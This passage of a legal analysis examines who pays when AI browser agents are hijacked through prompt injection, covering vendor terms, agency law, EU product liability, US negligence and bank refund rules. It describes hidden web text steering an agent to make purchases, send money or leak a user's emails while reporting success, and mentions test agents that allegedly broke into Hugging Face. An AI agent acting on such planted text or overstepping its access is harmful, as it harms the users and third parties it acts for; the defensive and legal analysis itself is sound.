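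OpenAI requires oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing what the agent does. This duty to supervise is awkward too, because OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer.

Vendors already accept a potentially large risk over copyright. If someone sues a business customer because the model's output infringes a copyright, OpenAI and Anthropic will generally cover the claim, and Anthropic's cap on damages doesn't apply to that promise. Vendors evidently can take on legal risk when customers demand it, although they may find copyright claims easier to predict than what an AI browser will find in a user's inbox.

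### Electronic agents and human agents

American law gives the vendors' position some support. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. In their official comments, the drafters compare the program to a tool and hold whoever uses it generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own.

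If Ana asks her agent to buy flour and it buys the wrong brand, this rule makes sense. The supermarket received a valid order through her account and could not have known she preferred another brand. Without a rule like this, customers could cancel any automated purchase they regretted by blaming their software.

The act does let an individual cancel the result of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the other side's system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. But this provision covers an error "made by the individual", so an error by Ana's own agent doesn't clearly qualify. Most online shops also show the basket before checkout, which gives a chance to correct the error.

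Ordinary agency law, which governs people who act for others, leads to similar results by another route. It calls the person giving the instructions the principal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks American courts probably won't treat AI agents as legal persons, so they will ask whether a person or company authorised the conduct. Three doctrines could make Ana responsible:

- *Actual authority* comes from what she told the agent, through instructions and settings, or from what those imply. Asking for the ingredients of a recipe implies permission to add flour to the basket.
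- *Apparent authority* comes from what she led someone else to believe. It can bind her to a transaction she didn't want if the other party reasonably concluded, from her own conduct, that she had authorised it.
- *Ratification* happens when she learns of an unauthorised act and knowingly keeps the benefit. If Ana notices the twelve pineapples and makes a large fruit salad, she will have trouble refusing to pay for them.

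### An agent working for someone else

These rules assume that the agent is trying, however badly, to do its principal's work, but a hijacked agent is working for an attacker. When Ana's agent messages her contacts on a stranger's instructions, she hasn't given it actual authority to do so, and she hasn't ratified the messages if she doesn't know about them.

The tool comparison doesn't settle who is responsible for a hijacking. The owner of a hammer is responsible for what they hit with it, but not usually for what a burglar does after stealing it. A hijacking falls between these cases because Ana started the agent and the stranger redirected it while it was running. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. Evidence about security procedures can help show this, but Ana's valid login would prove only that the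 order came through her account, not that she was directing the agent.

Apparent authority is the supermarket's best argument. Ana signed in and let software use her session, and the supermarket had no way to tell the software's actions from hers. A court might reasonably make her, rather than the innocent supermarket, bear the loss. That would settle her dispute with the supermarket but leave open whether she could recover the money from the vendor, which supplied the agent that the stranger fooled. Vendors treat the two disputes as one when their contracts make her responsible for everything.

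If a human assistant took instructions from a thief, Ana might have to honour a purchase the assistant made, but she could then sue the assistant for disloyalty or carelessness. If the assistant is software, she might still have to honour the purchase, but she would have no such claim unless the vendor were liable in the assistant's place.

Courts have begun to look at the companies behind AI systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let discrimination claims proceed against a supplier of software that screens job applicants, on the theory that the supplier was the employers' agent. A Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's false statements. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz discusses both cases but finds no settled answers on when a consumer's AI agent can bind the consumer.

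Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Ana's friend sued both Ana and the vendor, neither could use that defense, but each could still argue that they took reasonable care or that the stranger caused the loss.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity also shows that a user's permission may not settle who is responsible. Perplexity's Comet logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Perplexity argued that Comet runs on the customers' own devices and that no Perplexity server contacts Amazon, according to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI agents. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Comet probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity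 appealed. The case is about access to Amazon's computers, not compensation for a hijacking, but the judge was willing to treat the access as Perplexity's conduct even though customers had asked for it.

### Employers

The argument from choice is stronger for an organisation than for a household. An employer decides which browsers its staff may use, can restrict those browsers' access to company systems, and may be able to negotiate with the vendor or buy insurance. It also holds information about people who had no part in the decision. If an accountant's agent sends clients' tax records to an attacker, the clients will reasonably expect the firm to answer for it.

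European data protection law largely supports this view. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must protect it with appropriate security, and people harmed by a violation can claim compensation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that an organisation doesn't escape liability just because outsiders caused a leak, and that it must prove it was in no way responsible. The court also held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, so an employer that had restricted its agents sensibly would have a defence.

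The employer's contract with the vendor may help very little. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and Anthropic's indemnity covers claims about intellectual property, not stolen client records. A business could try to rely on the clause that requires Anthropic to protect the customer's confidential information with reasonable care. Even if that worked, a firm that had spent $12,000 over the previous year could recover at most $12,000 under the liability cap, and the terms exclude lost business and damage to its reputation.

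Large companies can ask for better terms. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that businesses require vendors to indemnify them for an agent's unauthorised conduct, and notes that such a contract doesn't bind consumers or regulators. A small firm will usually have to accept the standard terms or do without the product.

Employers also have to work out what happened. An agent uses an employee's valid login, so a company's records may show the employee downloading a file that the agent took. *Perplexity Comet*, United Nations University's assessment of that browser for organisations, warns that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the human user. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, wants companies to give each agent its own identity and permissions, and a human owner who is accountable for it. Separate identities would make investigations fairer, but naming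 an owner could move the blame to an employee who neither chose the product nor saw the attack. The employer should bear that loss because it allowed the agent into its systems.

For an organisation with sensitive client data and a contract that pays almost nothing, blocking AI browsers, as Gartner advised, is an understandable response.

### Where consumer law overrides the contract

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that some jurisdictions don't allow all of the disclaimers and limits in their terms. OpenAI has separate terms for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

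Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including clauses that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly and some that force consumers into arbitration. A clause that made Ana responsible for every hijacking, including one caused by a flaw the vendor knew about, would be an obvious clause to challenge.

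Another EU directive, on digital content and services, requires a product to have the security that consumers can reasonably expect. A vendor can supply something less secure only if it specifically tells the customer about the shortfall and the customer expressly and separately accepts it. A warning on a help page wouldn't be enough. Vendors could argue that nobody can reasonably expect perfect resistance to prompt injection when the whole industry admits that no product has it. Even if Ana won, the directive itself would entitle her only to a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract. Whether she could recover the money an attacker took would depend on national law.

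The UK's Consumer Rights Act has a similar fairness test and some firmer rules. A business can't exclude or limit its liability for digital content that falls short of the required quality. It must provide services with reasonable care and skill, and it can't limit its liability for them to less than the price paid. An AI browser combines downloaded software with a continuing service, so the outcome could depend on which part failed. If the service failed, a cap of 12 months' fees might meet the minimum, but a court could still find it unfair.

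American customers have less protection. Some states, including Massachusetts, limit businesses' ability to disclaim the basic warranties on consumer goods, but it's debatable whether an AI subscription counts as goods. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law, under which a company can't use a contract to avoid liability for fraud or deliberate harm. It generally can't avoid liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, either, but it can usually limit its liability for ordinary negligence. A vendor that ignored a working attack for months would therefore face more legal risk than one caught by a new attack, although the customer would have to prove how careless the vendor had been.

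For most people, the small size of their claim is a bigger obstacle. Few lawyers would take a $500 case against OpenAI, and the ban on class actions prevents thousands of customers from combining their claims in one lawsuit. OpenAI does allow individual claims in small claims court, and if at least 25 people with similar complaints use the same lawyers, an arbitrator hears the complaints in batches. But a customer who has lost money to a hijacked agent will probably try the bank or card company first, where OpenAI and Microsoft already send people with payment problems.

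## The case that the vendor should pay

People who want vendors to pay for hijackings point to the vendor's greater control over the agent. Ana can sign her agent out of the supermarket or stop using it, but only the vendor can change how it handles a stranger's comment. The vendor decided to let a model read strangers' text and act in customers' accounts. It can look for attacks across all its users and repair every copy at once, while Ana may never see the text that hijacked her agent. When OpenAI says that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, it also concedes that attackers will hijack some of its customers' agents.

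### Control, incentives and profit

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a hijacking, that is usually the vendor. A vendor that had to repay customers could weigh the cost of each new hard limit against the losses the limit would prevent, using attack data that nobody outside the company has. If customers bear the losses, the vendor has less reason to add a limit that slows its agent, because few buyers can tell which agent is safer.

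Others argue from fairness. In the *Monash University Law Review*, Michael Duffy warned against legal ideas that would let companies profit from AI and escape liability for the harm it does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes him in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill on AI and liability. The analysis also quotes a campaign group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which wrote that those who reap AI's benefits "must also accept the risks and responsibilities".

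Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, thinks the maker of a recklessly designed AI agent should pay for the damage it causes. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents at a hearing in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would also hold users liable if they deploy an agent recklessly.

None of them was writing about hijacked browsers. Hawley's examples were agents that crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. The same reasoning applies fairly well to hijackings, but those also involve a criminal, whom the vendor will want to blame.

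### The EU's rule on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes much of this argument law. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

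Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and the company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it meets relevant cybersecurity requirements, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so a security vulnerability can make it defective.

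Even so, not every successful injection proves a defect. A vendor could argue that the public can't expect an agent that nobody can fool, just as it doesn't expect a perfect spam filter. A customer could reply that people do expect a shopping agent not to delete their photos because of a comment under a recipe. Courts will have to decide how much resistance to injection is enough, as the directive sets no numerical threshold.

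A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this argument for software it still controls, and it keeps control as long as it can supply updates. It is also liable if the product became unsafe because it failed to provide a necessary security update, but not if the customer failed to install one. When the German government introduced its own version of the law, it explained that manufacturers can often still prevent faults after a sale through updates and connected services, according to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

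Turning down reports of attacks could count against a vendor in court. SC Media reports that, apart from Google, the companies whose browsers Zenity attacked said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't think they were worth fixing. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a vendor that couldn't reproduce a flaw than to one that had already seen it or didn't think it was worth fixing.

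### Getting the evidence

The directive also helps customers get evidence, since the vendor usually holds the records of what the agent read and did. Once Ana has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose what it has and, if proportionate, to present it in a form she can understand. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

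If the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only needs to show that a defect probably existed or that it probably caused her loss, without explaining how the model works. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption.

Under Germany's new act, courts can also order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers, although a third party's refusal doesn't create a presumption of defect, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The power to order disclosure could matter when a browser company uses another company's model.

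Consumer advocates wanted more. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Felix Methmann of the German consumer federation vzbv asked for a right to obtain evidence before suing and, if future incidents showed a need, a compensation fund that used no public money. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, saw little need for the evidence right, because companies that expect a disclosure order have reason to hand over evidence before a trial. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and warned of higher prices, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026).

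Methmann has the better argument when losses are small, because few people would sue over €500 just to find out whether an attacker had hijacked their agent.

A vendor can't exclude or cap liability under the directive by contract, so a $100 limit would have no effect on such a claim. If one company supplies the browser and another supplies a defective model inside it, Ana can claim the full amount from either. She can also claim against an importer or authorised representative in the EU if the manufacturer is based elsewhere.

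### Who can use the new rule

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and another 12 countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress. Germany has since finished, publishing its act on 27 October. A directive generally gives people no direct claim against a private company until their country implements it, so customers in late countries may have to wait to claim under it.

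The old rules still apply to products already on the market, but Jones Day (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring such a product under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. Letting an agent pay bills when it could previously only summarise pages might well qualify, but a routine bug fix wouldn't. Vendors update AI browsers so often that lawyers will probably argue about which version a customer was using.

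### The losses it leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted private data, but not for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. The table shows how these rules apply to things a hijacked agent might do.

| What the hijacked agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off Ana's heating through a smart-home website, and her pipes burst | Yes | The hijacking damaged her property |
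| Deletes the only copies of her family photos | Yes | It destroyed private data |
| Deletes photos that she can restore free from a backup | Probably not | She has no material loss |
| Deletes files that she uses for both work and family | No | The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even in part |
| Sends €5,000 to an attacker | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Copies her private emails to an attacker | No | A leak doesn't destroy or corrupt the data |

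The last two rows list the losses people worry about most. Zenity's demonstrations mostly involved stealing data, taking over accounts and buying things, and the directive would give a victim little help with any of these. Ana could still sue for breach of contract, for negligence under national law or for a violation of data protection law, but usually without the directive's help with proof.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Negligence claims can cover financial loss where national law allows it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

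Users of AI browsers probably lost less from the withdrawal than the title suggests. Under the proposal, they would still have had to prove the vendor was at fault. Its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk AI systems, which probably wouldn't have included a shopping agent. For other systems, a court could have presumed the causal link only if proving it would have been excessively difficult for the customer.

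### Why American law may not reach stolen money

An American customer could sue the vendor for negligence. They would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their loss.

However, American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. They worry that one careless act could make a company liable to a huge number of people for sums it couldn't predict. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income after a large gas leak near Los Angeles, because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage. A customer whose agent sends $5,000 to a thief may face the same objection. Courts make exceptions, particularly when the two sides have a special relationship, and they have disagreed about how the rule applies to stolen data. If the rule does apply, the customer must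 rely mainly on the contract, including its cap on liability.

Alternatively, the customer could claim that the AI browser is a defective product. A court would have to treat software as a product, as one recently did for an AI app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the family of a teenager who had died could bring product claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, as long as the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Letting an agent read a stranger's comment and then use a bank account is clearly a design choice. But the ruling was preliminary, and the case involved a death rather than only a financial loss.

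Many states also require the customer to show that the company could have used a reasonable alternative design. California law is easier on customers, who can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) also bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

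"Simple" is the better description of the law. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the argument successfully, and its main example was the Canadian airline that blamed its chatbot and lost. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill would exclude relevant evidence about causes and other people's fault, but the final law expressly allows it.

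So AB 316 changes little after a hijacking, because the vendor can still blame the attacker and the customer must still prove the rest of the case.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would go further, but none appears to have become law. The most useful to a customer who lost money is a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the draft would let people sue AI developers for financial harm and make unreasonable contractual limits on liability unenforceable. People suing over a "manifestly unreasonable" design wouldn't have to show that a better one existed.

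Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill also has a section on unconscionable limits on liability. A newer bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable for hacking by AI agents if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This newer bill might cover a browser agent that an attacker uses to take over accounts, although the senators seem to have had other kinds of attack in mind.

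Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to describing a hijacking. It would forbid certain agents that represent users online from acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and would require their providers to keep records that the user can read (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). An agent that emails a stranger the contents of its user's inbox would break the first rule. Contracts couldn't waive these duties, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, so Ana could still have to dispute the pineapple order with the supermarket.

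A federal law could also weaken protection. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies that would come with power to override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the law might displace AB 316.

### Lawsuits over AI agents

No publicly reported lawsuit in 2026 appears to involve a customer whose AI browser was hijacked. The closest cases concern agents that caused harm without an outside attacker. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its test agents' July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. He is seeking an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Florida's attorney general and a non-profit have also sued. OpenAI is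 contesting the non-profit's case and points to its published technical report and its decision to slow development, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

These cases may show how judges think about a company's responsibility for its agents. Bonta argues that internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe tests, and much the same argument supports making vendors pay. However, OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it can't make two arguments that a vendor could make if a customer's agent were hijacked: that the customer gave the agent its task, and that a criminal redirected it.

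### "A criminal did it"

The attacker is plainly more to blame than the vendor, but that doesn't settle whether the vendor should pay as well. Under the EU directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

American law is less certain. Someone else's crime can relieve a careless party of liability if nobody could have foreseen it, but usually not if the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. A landlord who leaves the street door unlocked, for example, may have to compensate a tenant who is robbed. Vendors publish articles about prompt injection, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Even so, a jury might assign part of the fault to the attacker. In states where each wrongdoer pays only its own share,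 the customer would then lose the attacker's share if the police couldn't find the attacker.

The research on hard limits further weakens the vendor's excuse. SPIDES stopped every attack in testing, even when the attacker chose the agent's actions. So whether an attacker who fools the model can take the user's money depends partly on what the vendor's code allows the model to do.

### Whether a safer design existed

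Vendors have a better reply here, because SPIDES and Untrusted Content Masking depend on labels that no shipping browser appears to read, and SPIDES got its perfect score on mock websites. A vendor could fairly say that the approach was promising but experimental, and that it couldn't have sold a browser built that way last year.

Cost matters too. American judges sometimes test for negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company should take a precaution if

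cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

In the worst case of the earlier rough estimate, where one page in 1,000 carries an attack, hijackings cost the average user $5 a year. SPIDES added about 20 to 76 cents to each task's cost. For someone who delegates 100 tasks a year, SPIDES would cost $20 to $76 to prevent $5 of losses, so a court might excuse a vendor for leaving it out of everyday browsing.

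The answer changes if the vendor uses it only where a mistake would be expensive. Using it for five banking tasks a year would add at most $3.80, and those tasks probably account for much of the money at risk. The $5 also excludes the harm from stolen emails. All these figures are rough.

A customer may not need a research prototype, because rival products can serve as evidence. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude for Chrome's rivals worked without being able to run new code inside a web page. Perplexity has restricted Comet's access to files, so that limit was evidently practical. Anthropic could answer that running code lets its agent do useful things that others can't. Under the EU directive, a better product or a later update also doesn't by itself prove that the original was defective. But a vendor that gives its agent an unusually dangerous power should have to show why customers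 need it.

The directive's "state of the art" defence is narrower than its name suggests. The manufacturer must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody could fix. OpenAI, Google and Britain's NCSC have all described prompt injection publicly, so a vendor could hardly claim that the basic weakness was undiscoverable. It might do better with a new kind of attack, if the court decided that the attack exposed a separate defect. The defence would not be available in Finland.

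### What a warning is worth

Vendors tell customers to supervise their agents and keep them away from sensitive accounts. Under the EU directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. American courts give warnings more weight, but many still expect a company to remove a danger when it reasonably can, rather than only warn about it.

How much a warning should count depends on whether the customer could have acted on it. "Check the agent's work" doesn't help Ana much when an attack is hidden in text she can't see, or when the agent reports success while copying her emails. Yan's participants often approved overreach even when the request plainly described it. Some warnings also look like a poor substitute for hard limits, such as withholding cookies by default.

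Microsoft's advice not to use Copilot for banking is different, because it is specific about the danger and easy to follow. Someone who ignores it has made a choice, and both the EU directive and most American states allow a court to reduce compensation for a person who was partly at fault. If a court could award the full $5,000 an attacker took, and it put 20% of the blame on the customer, the vendor would owe $4,000. Ana only asked her agent to shop for pancakes, so a court would have little reason to reduce her compensation.

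## The case for sharing losses through banks, payment networks and shops

To make a vendor pay, Ana would usually have to prove a defect or carelessness in court. But if a thief spends $500 with her stolen debit card, her bank normally refunds most of it without asking how she lost the card. Banks could treat hijackings the same way, refunding the customer first and then dividing the loss with card networks and shops under rules much like those they already use for fraud.

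The customer could get a refund without hiring a lawyer or explaining how the model went wrong. A bank can spread the cost over millions of accounts, and it may notice when a dozen customers suddenly pay the same stranger. But a refund depends on whether the payment fits a legal definition, and lawmakers wrote those definitions before anyone could hijack a customer's software by posting a comment on a web page.

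### Refunds in the United States

Regulation E governs electronic transfers from American consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It defines a transfer as unauthorised, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, if a person "other than the consumer" initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

When someone loses a card or code, or a thief steals it, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they tell the bank:

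- They bear at most $50 if they report it within two business days of finding out.
- They bear at most $500 if they take longer.
- If they wait more than 60 days after receiving a statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer, they may also bear any later losses that an earlier report would have prevented, as ANB Bank's *Credit and Debit Card Billing Issues* warns customers.

The middle amount comes from a short calculation:

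customer's share = the smaller of $500 and (losses in the first two business days, up to $50, + later losses before the report)

The CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, gives the example of a customer who learns of a theft on Monday and reports it on Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer is liable for $50 of the first amount and all of the second, up to a cap of $500, so they bear $500 and the bank bears the other $200. The bank can't charge the customer more for being careless, even if they wrote their PIN on the card.

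The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If Ana lends her brother her debit card to buy milk and he buys a television, she pays for the television. If a thief gets the card from her through fraud or robbery, the thief's transfers are unauthorised.

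Credit cards come under a different law, which caps the customer's share of unauthorised use at $50, and the card networks usually waive even that. But the law doesn't count a purchase as unauthorised if the person making it had actual or *apparent* authority. A card company could therefore argue that an agent using Ana's valid login appeared to have her permission. The wording of Regulation E doesn't allow that argument so easily.

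### Refunds in the UK and the EU

British law has separate rules for payments the customer didn't authorise and payments the customer made after being tricked. A bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss. The customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which means far more than ordinary carelessness.

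Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most consumers tricked by a fraudster into making a bank transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving providers split the cost equally, up to £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026). If a fake builder talked Ana into sending him £5,000, her bank and his would each bear about £2,500. These rules don't cover card payments.

The EU's current payment law, PSD2, similarly requires refunds for unauthorised payments, with a €50 share for the customer and the same exception for gross negligence. People who were tricked into paying have no general right to a refund under PSD2. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. Banks could then recover the money from an online platform that had left fraudulent content up after a warning. The agreement includes a long transition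 period, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026.

A bank might invoke the gross negligence exception against a customer who ignored Microsoft's advice not to use Copilot for banking. That seems too harsh for someone who used a heavily advertised product in the ordinary way. The bank would have a better case against a customer who had turned off every request for approval.

### When the attacker deceives only the agent

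Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay a £60 electricity bill, and hidden text on a page leads it to send £5,000 to a stranger. She never agreed to that payment, but nobody tricked her, because she never saw the text. Her bank could argue that the payment was authorised, since the order came from her own software in her logged-in session, and that the rules for scam victims don't apply, since the attacker deceived only the software. If both arguments succeeded, she would get no refund, even though British banks normally refund customers whose logins are stolen and customers who are tricked into sending a transfer.

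American law raises the same problem in different words. The result under Regulation E depends on who "initiated" the transfer.

| How a court might see the payment | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ana made it, using the agent as her tool | Authorised, so no refund |
| The vendor made it, after Ana gave it access to her account | Ana is liable, because the vendor exceeded her permission |
| The attacker made it, using Ana's agent without her permission | Unauthorised, so the bank bears all or most of the loss |

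In August 2026, a federal appeals court held in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the users were the ones accessing Amazon (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling gives banks some support for the first reading, since they could argue that a customer who uses a tool to visit a shop also uses it to pay. But the court limited its decision to computer-access law, and the agents in that case were doing what their users had asked.

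The same reasoning weakens the second reading. If the agent is only a tool, Ana can't have lent it her account as she might lend her brother a card. The bank would have to argue that she gave access to the vendor, which, as a company, can be a "person" under Regulation E. That argument fits a cloud browser on the vendor's servers better than a browser on Ana's laptop.

The third reading is the most sensible for a true hijacking, because a stranger chose the payment without anyone's authority. Linklaters' *Agentic payments* also describes payments that an agent makes on deceptive instructions as unauthorised. If such payments counted as authorised, Ana might be left with the loss. She would then be better off if the agent had leaked her banking password, because a thief who logged in with it would be making an unauthorised transfer in the ordinary sense.

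This reading wouldn't help with every bad purchase. If the agent misreads a recipe and buys the wrong flour, no attacker is involved, so the purchase seems to count as Ana's own. Even the twelve pineapples might not count as unauthorised if the supermarket delivers them to her, because she receives a benefit, however unwanted.

The bank would also need to find out quickly whether there had been an attack. An American bank generally has ten business days to investigate a disputed transfer, or longer if it credits the account in the meantime. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue*, the agent's records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. A bank that can't get those records may refuse customers who were attacked, or refund customers who falsely claim they were.

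European authentication rules would prevent some of these disputes. For many online payments, the bank must check the customer's identity in two ways and link the approval to the exact amount and recipient. An agent can't supply Ana's fingerprint, so the £5,000 transfer would normally stop until she approved it on her phone. If she approved it, she would struggle to call the payment unauthorised, but in Britain she could argue that she had been tricked. Small payments, payments to trusted recipients and some payments with saved cards can be exempt from the check.

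### What regulators and the industry have said

British authorities are still considering whether to change the rules for payments made by AI agents. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, said it would consider whether agent payments need new or changed rules (Payment Expert, 2026). Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the government's July consultation asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change. In a speech that month, reported by Pinsent Masons, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI "creates problems of law". He gave agents as an example, saying that a principal is typically responsible for an agent acting within its remit.

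That remit can be hard to define. Pinsent Masons notes in a separate analysis that a customer who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't authorised any particular purchase, so it's unclear which purchases would be unauthorised. If the agent spent £90 on a stranger's instructions, the purchase would be within the budget but have nothing to do with what the customer wanted.

Banks have good reason to resist a simple extension of the British scam rules. They didn't build the agent and struggle to tell when it is acting outside its instructions. Freshfields warns that the cost to payment firms could be large, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. It suggests they consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract. The customer would still get a quick refund, and the developer, which is best able to fix the agent, would bear some of the cost. But a bank has no contract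 with the makers of most AI browsers its customers install, so it would need a legal right to recover the money from them.

Shops don't agree on who should pay. In early 2026, the Payments Association, a British trade body, surveyed 100 senior finance, payments and risk leaders at online retailers. Its *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that only 41% were highly confident in their liability arrangements. When asked about a disputed £2,000 purchase by an AI agent, 24% said liability would depend on the specifics, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*.

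American Express has reportedly gone further and promised to cover erroneous purchases by AI agents registered on its network. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* gives only a secondhand account of the promise, and doesn't make clear whether it covers purchases by hijacked agents. The promise also might not help someone whose unregistered browser agent used a card saved at an online shop.

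### Signed mandates and limited tokens

Payment companies hope to make such disputes easier to settle by recording what the customer allowed. There were four major new standards by June 2026, according to the opening presentation at a meeting on agent payments that month, described in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). They include Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor. The Payments Association reports that all four global card schemes have also launched their own frameworks.

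In Visa's scheme, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a cryptographic key, so the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard replaces the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent. OpenAI and Stripe's token works only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. These limits hold even if an attacker hijacks the agent.

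Google's protocol adds a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what the customer approved. Suppose Ana's agent has put £6 of pancake ingredients in her basket and, because of the stranger's comment, £24 of pineapples. Under the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

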